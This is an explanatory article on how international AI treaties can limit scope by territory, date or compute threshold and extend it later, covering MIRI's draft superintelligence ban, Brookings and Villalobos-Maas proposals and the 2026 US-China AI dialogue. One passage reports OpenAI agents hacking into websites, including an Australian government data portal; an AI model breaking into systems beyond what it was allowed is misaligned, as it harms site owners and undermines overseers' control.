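# Limiting international AI agreements by region, date or capability, and extending them later

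## How a treaty sets, limits and extends its scope

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of commitments between states, sometimes joined by organisations such as the European Union, about how people under their authority may build, test, sell or use AI systems. If the commitments are legally binding, the agreement is a treaty. A treaty's scope is the territories, actors, activities, systems and dates to which its duties apply. Negotiators can make the scope broad from the start, or they can first limit it to some territories, later dates or the most powerful systems, and extend it afterwards.

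People disagree about whether AI treaties should start narrow. The legal tools for limiting a treaty's scope are much older than AI, and an invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose a group of states drafts a Testing Treaty. Its only duty is for each party to make developers on its territory submit every new AI model to an independent laboratory before release. One of these states, Norland, has a mainland and a self-governing island territory, the Outer Isles, which has several data centres. Another, Estmark, is keen on the treaty but slow to legislate.

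### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state to carry it out. Most modern treaties with many members also require the state to ratify, which is how it consents to be bound. *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a United Nations handbook for treaty drafters, explains that the time between signing and ratifying lets governments win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that missed the period for signing can normally accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratifying.

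Ratifying a treaty may not bind a state immediately. The treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, which usually requires a set number of ratifications. The 2000 UN convention against organised crime, for instance, required forty, followed by a ninety-day wait. A state that has consented to a treaty becomes a party only once the treaty is in force for that state.

Some treaties also set conditions on which states must ratify before they enter into force. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised states responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Such conditions bring in the states that matter most, but according to the United Nations handbook they normally cause delay. An AI treaty that required ratification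 by every state with a leading AI developer would face the same trade-off.

Suppose the Testing Treaty enters into force on day one, ninety days after the tenth ratification. Norland is among the ten ratifying states. Estmark has signed but not ratified, so its only duty is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty ends if Estmark makes clear that it will not join.

States can also apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force, which is called provisional application. The treaty must provide for this or the negotiating states must agree to it. Unless they have arranged otherwise, a state can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines let each state declare, when it ratified, that it would apply the central ban at once.

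### The rules that apply when the text is silent

In 1969, states wrote down the standard rules for treaties in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), which took effect in January 1980 and supplies a default wherever drafters leave a gap. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, counts 118 ratifications as of February 2026 and lists the United States among the states that have not ratified. But the UN handbook treats many of the rules, including the one on territory, as customary international law, which can bind states that never joined.

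Under Article 29, a treaty binds each party for its entire territory unless a different intention appears. Without a special clause, the Testing Treaty therefore covers Norland's Outer Isles from the start, even if no one in Norland considered them.

Under Article 28, a treaty does not bind a party in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ended, before the treaty entered into force for that party. Whether a treaty covers AI systems already in use therefore depends on how it defines the duty. A duty to test models before release would not apply to a model released a month before the treaty entered into force. But a duty to test every model "on the market" would arguably apply to that model if it were still on sale, because its sale continues.

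Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. A laboratory in Estmark can therefore keep releasing untested models until Estmark ratifies the treaty.

With no limits, a treaty among ten states covers, from its first day, all their territory, every developer there and every model released from that day on. Its scope can widen further only if another state joins.

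### Limiting the duty by territory

A territorial clause lets a party choose which of its territories a treaty covers and add others later. If Norland, a hypothetical state, ratifies for its mainland only, a developer in its capital must submit its models from day one, but a developer in its Outer Isles need not, even though the same government is responsible for the foreign affairs of both. To extend the duty to the Outer Isles, Norland notifies the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records (often the UN Secretary-General). The other parties do not vote on the extension. Under the territorial clause of the 1951 Refugee Convention, an extension takes effect on the ninetieth day after the notification arrives, or when the convention enters into force for that state, if later.

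Treaty clauses on dependent territories have either excluded them by default or included them by default. The 1948 Genocide Convention covered a party's dependent territories only if the party extended it to them by notification. A 1956 convention on recovering maintenance payments abroad covered them unless the party gave notice, when joining, that it excluded them. Most treaties now contain no such clause, but some states still specify their territories when they join. According to the United Nations handbook, the Netherlands accepted the Convention on the Rights of the Child for its European part in 1995, extended it to the Netherlands Antilles in 1997 and added Aruba in 2000.

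A regional limit can also apply to membership. Some treaties are closed to states outside a certain group unless the existing parties admit them. Villalobos and Maas include these among "plurilateral" treaties in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of treaty design for AI. If the Testing Treaty were open only to Norland's neighbours, extending it to a distant state would require the consent of both the members and that state.

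### Limiting the duty by date

The treaty could instead drop the territorial clause and postpone the duty. It still enters into force on day one, and all ten states are parties from then and must begin any preparation the text demands, such as accrediting laboratories. Developers have to submit models only from the second anniversary, when the duty starts automatically, without a vote or notification. Much of the attraction of a fixed date seems to be that a government that has changed its mind by then must either withdraw or persuade the others to amend the treaty.

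A treaty can vary the timing of its duties in several ways. A phase-in is a schedule on which duties begin or grow stricter. For example, the laboratories might test for help with cyberattacks from year two and for help with biological weapons from year four. A grace period gives some parties longer than others to comply, so three states without a suitable laboratory might have until year six. A sunset clause ends a duty on a set date unless the parties renew it.

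### Limiting the duty by capability

The remaining version applies everywhere and at once, but only to powerful models. Negotiators need some way to measure power, and most often they reach for training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication, as Our World in Data (2026) defines it. (The similar-looking term FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations a chip performs each second.)

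The number of operations in a training run is estimated rather than counted directly. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods, one based on the model's architecture and the quantity of training data, the other on the hardware and the training time. As a hypothetical example of the second method, if 10,000 chips each carried out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the product of the three numbers would be about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. With 30,000 chips, it would be about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP.

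A compute threshold is a legal limit stated in FLOP. If the Testing Treaty applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a figure chosen here for round arithmetic, it would exclude the run on 10,000 chips and just cover the run on 30,000. The drafters must also define what counts toward the total. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* includes both the main training run and fine-tuning, the later and usually shorter training that adapts a model. If a treaty left fine-tuning out, developers would have a reason to shift work into it.

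This version binds all ten parties across all their territory from the first day, but if only two of them have a developer working at that scale, the duty has no practical effect in the other eight until a developer there completes a training run above the threshold. Lawyers call such an event a trigger, meaning an occurrence or a measured capability that brings an inactive duty into operation. No government has to make a decision for this to happen. To cover smaller models, however, the parties have to lower the threshold.

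The parties may well need to lower a compute threshold over time, because compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. If a new method cuts the computation needed to a tenth, a model that would have taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP can be matched with 2 × 10^25, and nobody has to submit the equally capable model for testing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that better data and algorithms would likewise allow development to continue under a cap on training compute. Drafters could instead base the threshold on capability, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, but someone would then have to test a model to find out whether the treaty requires it to be tested.

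### Limits on actors and subjects

Treaties that limit their scope by region, date or capability often have other limits too. A carve-out exempts a subject or activity from all of a treaty's duties. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, exempts national defence. A duty may also apply only to certain actors, such as companies above a given turnover. Each added limit narrows the scope further, so a Testing Treaty that covered only Norland's mainland, only models above 10^26 FLOP and only civilian work might apply to a single company there.

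Each of these boundaries also gives a developer a way to avoid the treaty's restrictions. The developer could move its training to the Outer Isles, release a model the week before the duty starts, stop just short of the threshold, or relocate to Estmark. This is displacement, the movement of a restricted activity to a place, actor or class of system that the treaty does not cover.

A single state can also reduce its own duties by making a reservation, which is a statement made when it signs or joins that excludes or modifies the effect of a provision for that state. Norland might reserve the right not to submit models that it builds for its police. The Vienna Convention allows this unless the treaty forbids reservations or permits only other kinds, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states may object, but unless the treaty sets a different rule,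 a state that stays silent for twelve months counts as having accepted. Another party may then rely on the same exception in its dealings with Norland. If a treaty has only a few parties and each consented only on condition that all would apply the whole text, a reservation needs every party's acceptance. This stricter rule could well matter for an AI agreement among a handful of leading powers.

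Unless the treaty provides otherwise, Norland can withdraw its reservation at any time without anyone's permission. Withdrawal is therefore another way to widen the treaty's scope, and one of the easiest. Norland cannot ratify only some of the articles unless the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree.

### Extending the duty by a new agreement

If a treaty has no built-in way to widen a duty, the parties have to amend the treaty. By default, every state that has consented to the treaty may take part in negotiating the amendment, and the amendment does not bind a party that declines it.

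Suppose the ten parties agree that a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP will take effect once six of them ratify it. Six do, and they begin testing models above 10^25, while Norland, which has not ratified, still tests only those above 10^26. If Estmark then joins, it becomes a party to the amended treaty, and also to the old version in its relations with Norland, unless it declares a different intention. Some treaties avoid having two versions in force by placing technical details in an annex and providing that changes to it bind every party that does not object in time.

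Two or more parties may also modify the treaty between themselves if the text allows it. If the text doesn't address this, they may still do so as long as the change does not affect the other parties' rights or obligations or undermine the treaty's purpose.

A framework convention sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. According to Villalobos and Maas, such a convention normally contains objectives, broad commitments and provisions for standing bodies, including a regular conference of the parties. The commitments bind at once, even though they are vague. In the example, the convention might oblige states to "take measures" against dangerous AI models, and the testing duty would follow in a protocol that binds only the states that ratify it. Villalobos and Maas also describe a hybrid, in which the parent treaty regulates in detail whatever states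 already agree on. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste regulated transport in detail and left liability to a protocol.

### Phases that tighten and phases that loosen

Most of the changes described so far add to states' duties, but others reduce them. Lowering the Testing Treaty's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP tightens the treaty, because more models need testing, and raising the threshold to 10^27 loosens it. Finke focuses on loosening an agreement in which states cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model, then raise the cap in steps, each after an agreed condition has been met. He calls each of these a "relaxation condition" and reserves "termination condition" for one that ends the agreement for good.

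Whether a treaty is designed to tighten or loosen over time matters most when governments cannot agree on what to do next. If the treaty contains a timetable of stricter duties, its duties still become stricter on schedule. If it contains a sunset clause, the duty ends. If a limit can be loosened only after a vote that the threat has receded, the limit stays in place, possibly long after the reason for it has gone.

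## The case for starting narrow and extending later

Suppose the ten states negotiating the Testing Treaty also discuss a cap on the computing power used to train any model. All ten accept testing, but four reject the cap. If the other six insist on one treaty containing both, they will get six parties at most, and perhaps none, since the six may not want to accept a limit that four rivals have refused. If they leave the cap out for now, they will get ten parties, along with laboratories, inspectors and a habit of reporting to one another, much of which a cap would also need. When the ten governments reconsider the cap a few years later, each will know more about the others' AI industries, and breaking a cap in secret would be harder.

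People who favour starting narrow usually compare a limited agreement with the likely alternative, which is often no agreement. They also expect the first agreement to make the next one easier. But they disagree about what to leave out at the start. Some would keep most duties vague, some would begin with a small group of states, and some would begin with talks and no duties. Each plan relies on a different guess about why governments would go on to the next step, and these guesses are easier to doubt than the case for the first step.

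### Many subjects, few firm duties

Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention on AI that would cover almost every subject at once but be precise about only a few. Its subjects would include banned uses, safety standards, joint research, emergencies and the sharing of AI's benefits. It would take the hybrid form, with specific duties and a way to check compliance where states already agree, and protocols for the rest.

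It is debatable how much states already agree on. Villalobos and Maas cite UN General Assembly resolutions that commit member states to AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and consistent with human rights. Few governments would object to those words, but they barely specify what a developer must do. Villalobos and Maas also see growing support for banning some kinds of AI outright. Their candidates include highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, systems that might be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and systems that many people could easily misuse. Companies now sell AI agents, which carry out tasks online with little supervision, so a ban on systems that plan far ahead would probably meet more commercial opposition today than when Villalobos and Maas proposed it.

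Villalobos and Maas want a wide scope partly because they fear rival treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on rules for model safety that were light enough to protect their lead. China might then gather countries of the Global South around stricter rules on risk and a larger share of AI's benefits. A framework convention could offer something to both camps by setting general duties to reduce risks and share benefits, with protocols on each to follow. It would also assure every member of a place in later negotiations, a point they take from the legal scholar Timothy Meyer. States seem to care about this. Brazil stayed out of the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention until 2022, and India was still outside when Villalobos and Maas wrote, partly because neither country had helped to negotiate it.

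Supporters of starting narrow also point to uncertainty about the technology. A technology is easiest to control early, before anyone knows its effects, but is hard to control by the time people know them. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. A convention with later protocols lets governments set up the institutions early and write the detailed rules once they know more. If negotiators rush a detailed treaty, they could lock in the wrong rules for decades, because treaties with many parties are so hard to amend.

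Villalobos and Maas acknowledge drawbacks to starting with a framework convention. Its general commitments set a minimum that keen governments can exceed, but reluctant ones may do no more than that. AI may also cause harm sooner than climate change does, or harm that is harder to repair, so they doubt whether it is safe to begin with vague duties. They also repeat legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's warning that states tend to choose a framework convention when they are already deadlocked, so negotiations on the first serious protocol start from the same deadlock.

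The remedies lie in how the convention is drafted. It would list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and allow for others on subjects that nobody had foreseen. If states would not accept full verification at once, the convention could include a basic system that the conference of the parties could strengthen without a new protocol. The parties could also make access to their markets, or to some of the benefits of AI, conditional on compliance.

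Under this plan, governments take the next step because they have promised to negotiate it and because refusing costs them money. The promise is the weaker motive, because a government can attend every session and still reject every draft. The protocols to many framework conventions have taken effect only after a decade or more. Financial pressure could persuade even a government that trusts nobody. But this pressure works only if the members control something the reluctant state needs, such as a large market or advanced AI systems. It therefore depends on some of the most powerful states joining early, when the convention has the least to offer them.

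### The willing states first

A convention meant for every state gives reluctant states a say in how fast it develops. Wan, Tefera and colleagues discuss military AI, especially autonomous weapons, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, which draws on research they did at an Uppsala University event in April 2026. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but those talks run by consensus, and the states most active in developing the weapons are blocking binding rules. Wan and colleagues want the states that favour rules to stop waiting for the others and write a treaty among themselves.

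Their model is the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over an area. In 2007 a group of states, frustrated with vetoes in the same UN convention, began separate negotiations. Participants committed to a shared goal before the talks began and set a two-year deadline. They allowed votes, so no single state could block the text, and they included civil society groups. Wan and colleagues count 111 states that signed the resulting treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not, and both Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions. Even so, the Uppsala researchers argue that using these weapons now damages a state's reputation in a way it did not before.

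On this view, once enough states treat a weapon as unacceptable, embarrassment then leads some states outside the treaty to change their behaviour or eventually join. This is plausible, but cluster munitions are a mixed example, since the largest military powers never joined and the weapon is still in use. The comparison may also make limits on AI weapons look easier to enforce than they would be. Investigators can find unexploded bomblets in a field after an attack, but they would have much more trouble showing that software, rather than a human, had chosen a target.

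Wan and colleagues also studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, and the results are less encouraging for their proposal than the researchers suggest. They ranked the agreements by how compliance was checked, from independent inspection down to no oversight. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The researchers infer that states accept inspections when adversaries have everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it.

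A coalition of willing states that leaves out the leading rival military powers might produce a clear rule and a growing list of signatories. But nothing in the data suggests that it would lead to inspections, and supporters of starting narrow usually count on verification to make later, stricter limits possible.

The argument about timing holds up better. Armed forces have not yet built their plans around autonomous weapons, so governments could give them up with little loss. In ten years they might have trained a generation of officers to depend on them. If so, waiting for consensus would make it harder to reach, and a treaty with gaps would be worth having early.

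### The two leading powers first

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start instead with the two states that a coalition of the willing would most likely lack. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Alongside a draft agreement, they describe six stages through which governments might reach it. They call this a hypothetical scenario that they are not recommending, so the sequence is best treated as an illustration of how a narrow start could lead to a very demanding treaty.

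An agreement could start with the United States and China because companies in those countries do most of the work at the frontier. By one estimate, if only the United States stopped frontier development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. A bilateral agreement could therefore allow time to bring in other countries, but it could not replace a global one.

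In stage one, the two heads of state issue a joint declaration in which they rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. Both governments begin to track AI chips and research, and publish a limited part of what they find. They also fund research into verification methods, years before there are any limits to verify, and start talks with other interested governments.

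Stage two adds private disclosure. Senior officials responsible for AI and cybersecurity get a secure line to one another. Once a year, each government tells the other in confidence what its most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they run on, and the location and size of its data centres. It does not share algorithms or model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Each side also gives notice before it trains or deploys a model above an agreed size. Other countries start to use the bilateral arrangement as a template, voluntarily disclosing their data centres and large models on the same standardised forms.

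The first real limits come in stage three. The United States and China lead negotiations on a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the computation that Scher and colleagues attribute to DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model. The negotiations also cover moving AI chips into monitored facilities and restricting research. Meanwhile, the two governments test their methods for checking what chips are doing. More countries make their own commitments and invest in shared research facilities.

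The restrictions tighten through the first four stages, and the formal agreement takes effect in the fourth. In stage five, governments use the time gained to work on the problems that made superintelligence too dangerous to build, including alignment, misuse, economic upheaval and the concentration of power. They also set up joint protection for critical infrastructure and adapt the agreement as technology and politics change. In stage six, the world puts the solutions into practice and safely builds the superintelligence that had been banned.

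The first two stages are worth having even if no later stage follows. If a government knows roughly how many chips its rival has and hears about a large training run beforehand, it is less likely to mistake that run for preparation for an attack. Each side also gives up fairly little, because it can still do everything it had planned except the attacks it promises not to make.

Stage three, unlike the first two, would require both governments to stop their companies from building better models, and it is hard to see how two stages of disclosure would persuade them to. Disclosure and tested inspection methods remove the fear that the other side will cheat, but they don't give either government a reason to want a halt. A president who believed that superintelligence would be safe and would secure his country's advantage for the next century would refuse a ban even if inspectors could verify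 it perfectly. Scher and colleagues expect governments to agree once leaders understand the danger, but concede that the political will does not exist yet. Their path therefore depends on leaders changing their minds. The first two stages might help by giving officials a closer view of what the systems can do, but they can't guarantee that change.

They rely on influence and incentives to bring in the other countries. They think nearly all states would follow the United States and China, some for security guarantees or access to AI infrastructure and others under threat of sanctions. The two countries would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and only that council could amend it. This makes the agreement quick to change, but all other countries would have to accept rules they may have no vote on. India's attitude to the cybercrime convention suggests that some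 large countries would resent that.

### Talks before any limits

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also start with the US and China, but would ask even less of them. Their Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, proposes regular meetings between technical experts from the two governments. The experts would discuss a short list of dangers that both sides can treat as engineering problems: cyberattacks, errors that could wreck critical infrastructure, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They would compare how they test models for these dangers before release and how they reduce them.

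MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank. Each government adopts a precaution because it thinks the precaution is sensible, whatever the other does, so the two sides don't bargain over it. Their example is from 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but neither made its policy depend on the other's.

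Scher and colleagues treat the same episode as an agreement that stage one can build on. The Brookings reading seems closer to what happened, and the difference matters for extending such statements. If both governments would have kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons anyway, the declaration shows that they already agreed, but it is little evidence that either would give up something it wanted in exchange for the other doing the same.

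MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the talks narrow for practical reasons. When the United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade. They would therefore keep several disputes off the agenda, including US limits on chip exports, Chinese access to the best American models, and China's preference for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They also think other analysts expect too much. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would place some constraints on AI development in both countries. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes a crisis mechanism in which the governments define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation.

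They accept that red lines and limits on releasing models might enter the dialogue "eventually", once the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. But they also write that the governments should not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms, and that any wider forum that grows out of the talks should stay strictly non-regulatory. So they support the narrow start but have little enthusiasm for extending it. People who cite risk-reduction talks as the first step towards a treaty go further than these two writers would.

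Their plan assumes that governments take the next precaution because they have learned that it works. If Chinese engineers show American ones a better way to test a model for hacking skill, the Americans can adopt it the same week, without inspectors or ratification. This may be the fastest way to spread precautions that are useful and easy to take. But it does not help with precautions that require a large sacrifice and are worth taking only if the rival takes them too, such as delaying a powerful model by a year. Governments write treaties mainly to secure precautions like these.

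### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun talks of roughly this kind. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to April 2026, when Anthropic, a US developer, announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. After Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, officials on both sides confirmed that they would hold a dialogue on AI. If that account is right, fear of a new model did more to bring the governments together than any increase in trust.

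The first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place in September, during trade consultations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to make the dialogue a lasting arrangement, open a communication channel for AI-related incidents and meet again in November. The American account was similar, but the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

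The incident channel could help Washington persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack if American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure. OpenAI had already admitted that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche describes this use of the channel in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. Until the governments answer those questions, they will have done little more than promise to build a channel.

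Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. As he describes it, the agreement is a broader version of the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and it resembles the declaration in stage one of Scher and colleagues' imagined sequence. The agreement includes no way to check compliance, and "major" is open to interpretation. The Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

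It is unclear whether the US government wants binding rules at all. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that, at the Shenzhen gathering, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination to keep the technology under human control. But in the same week, Fox News quoted Trump as saying that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

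The dialogue is also more closely tied to trade than the Brookings plan proposed, which could hurt it. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted technical experts to lead the work and chip exports to stay out of it. Instead, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the talks as part of the trade consultations. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. The summit went ahead anyway, which suggests that the two governments can still talk about AI while they fight over chips. But either side could easily use the AI talks to retaliate for a new export rule.

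The next round was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that they then discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The governments would move from comparing tests to deciding whether to require them, and required testing is the central duty in the invented Testing Treaty. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A shared testing requirement would be a much smaller step, though each government would still need a reason to bind its own companies.

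## The case against partial coverage

Before a government restricts its own companies, it will want to know who the agreement would leave unrestricted. Suppose the ten parties to the Testing Treaty agree to cap training, and a team in Norland moves to Estmark, which never ratified the treaty, to train a larger model. The parties have then slowed their own companies without preventing the larger model, which now exists in a country where nobody has to test it.

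Some critics think this kind of displacement could make a narrow treaty worse than no treaty. Some of them would therefore cover every dangerous activity from the first day, in as many countries as possible, while others would sign no limits on AI at all.

### A draft that bans the frontier

The first camp has a complete treaty text, which Scher and colleagues wrote in fifteen articles with commentary. This formal agreement would take effect in the fourth of their six imagined stages. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

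The draft divides training runs into bands. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities. A run of that size takes about a week on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

A developer needs permission for a training run that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Its government must report the run in advance to the agreement's technical body, with the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing and check that it uses only methods on an approved list. This applies in every member country, so a French company would need American and Chinese consent to train a model of moderate size. The technical body can also pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities.

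Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans training, apart from exemptions discussed below.

Models that already exist need a separate rule. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Since no treaty can recall the downloaded copies, the draft limits how far people may improve existing models. It counts any new training on an older model as post-training, and bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Without this limit, a developer could take a model trained with far more compute than the ban allows and keep training it.

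The draft also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise let a small, permitted training run produce what only a large, banned one can produce today. The restrictions cover work on making general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreading training across many small sites, and designing and making better AI chips. An international office would sort this research into a controlled class, which governments monitor, and a prohibited class, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay unrestricted.

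Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think enforcement is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and governments could interview these people and track their jobs. But by their own estimate about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a project on a completely different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The research ban, which makes the training limits last, is therefore the part of the draft that inspectors would find hardest to check.

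The head of the technical body can change the FLOP thresholds or the research categories immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China, the Council's first members, each have a veto.

### The gaps the draft accepts

This is a sweeping treaty, but it starts with two states and sorts models into tiers, as many narrow treaties would. It leaves small training runs alone, lets people continue using existing models, and allows owners to keep up to sixteen H100s outside the inspected facilities. The *Summary*, a shorter account from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, compares a cluster of that size to a well-funded university laboratory's equipment. It also says that limits on large training runs alone would be "a solid start", and MIRI does not expect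 governments to go straight to the full agreement.

The disagreement with people who favour starting narrow is mostly about which gaps are tolerable. The draft accepts a gap if nobody could plausibly build superintelligence within it. An owner with sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so that gap is fairly harmless as long as methods do not improve much. A rule that tracked only newly made chips would fail this test because the stock of old chips is large enough to be dangerous. New chips may soon outnumber old ones, but Scher and colleagues are concerned with the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

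They are less certain about delays. Each party has 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities. The commentary considers a phase-in, under which data centres with more than 100,000 H100s would have ten days and those with more than 10,000 would have another thirty. A phase-in would suit intelligence agencies, which can find the largest sites first, but it would also give a dishonest government more time to hide the smaller ones.

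A second version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It uses the same FLOP figures (10^22, 10^23 and 10^24), but a footnote advises against taking smaller steps first because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". Scher and colleagues, by contrast, think cheaper early measures could build towards the full agreement. Even people who want a complete halt therefore disagree about whether a partial treaty is worth having on the way.

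The website version also has different institutions. It creates an International Superintelligence Agency, whose fifteen-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions need only a majority, so neither the United States nor China could block a tighter threshold alone. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead if the agency has not replied within thirty days, though the agency can extend that deadline. The research restrictions are also wider and include all work on kinds of AI other than machine learning. China and the United States would probably find the two-member council easier to accept, while almost every other country would prefer the website version.

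### Why outsiders matter

In a post about non-party states, MIRI argues that an AI treaty should cover every country. If only the cautious governments join and slow down, less careful developers elsewhere will carry on and take the lead, which could make a partial treaty more dangerous than none.

Outsiders can weaken the treaty long before one of them builds anything dangerous. A member could secretly move its research to a non-party state, and even the suspicion that it had done so would damage trust among the others. Few people can advance the most capable models, so an outside programme could gain a lot by recruiting a handful of them. Companies outside the treaty would have no compliance costs and could undercut companies inside it. Companies facing that competition would lobby their governments to leave the treaty or not to join. Members must also pay to monitor the outsiders, which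 costs each member most at the start, when there are many states to watch and few members to share the expense.

The most serious of these problems is probably the spread of better training methods. If researchers in Estmark discover how to train a powerful model on a tenth of the chips, the method will spread to other countries. Inspectors in Norland will then have to look for clusters a tenth of the size, which many more buildings could hold. Leaving Estmark out therefore weakens the limit everywhere, even if Estmark has too few chips to use the method. MIRI thinks an outsider without much computing power would need many years of research to completely erase the members' advantage.

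MIRI's answer is to make staying outside expensive and difficult. Members would not sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties, and might ban imports of their AI services. A country that joined would get access to the members' computing clusters for approved uses. People would still be bound by the duty not to assist prohibited research when they went abroad, so a Norland citizen who moved to Estmark to do it would risk arrest. If these measures failed, the draft would allow "protective actions" against any state that tries to build superintelligence. These start with measures such as sanctions and can escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres.

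Because of these measures, MIRI claims that incomplete membership is "not a deal-breaker". US companies design the vast majority of AI chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer makes nearly all of them, using machines from one Dutch supplier. A coalition that controlled those companies could restrict non-members without their consent. It would still need China, which is trying to build its own supply chain, and it would need to act before China succeeds.

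The case for the strikes is weaker. A treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Members promise one another not to treat a proper protective action as aggression, but Estmark has made no such promise. If it had nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, a strike could start the war that the treaty was meant to avoid.

The plan may also fall short of its own standard. MIRI hopes for membership at least as wide as that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining that treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues write that a single superintelligence built by an outsider would be comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and by that measure an AI treaty with the same record would have failed four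 times.

### Exempting an international project

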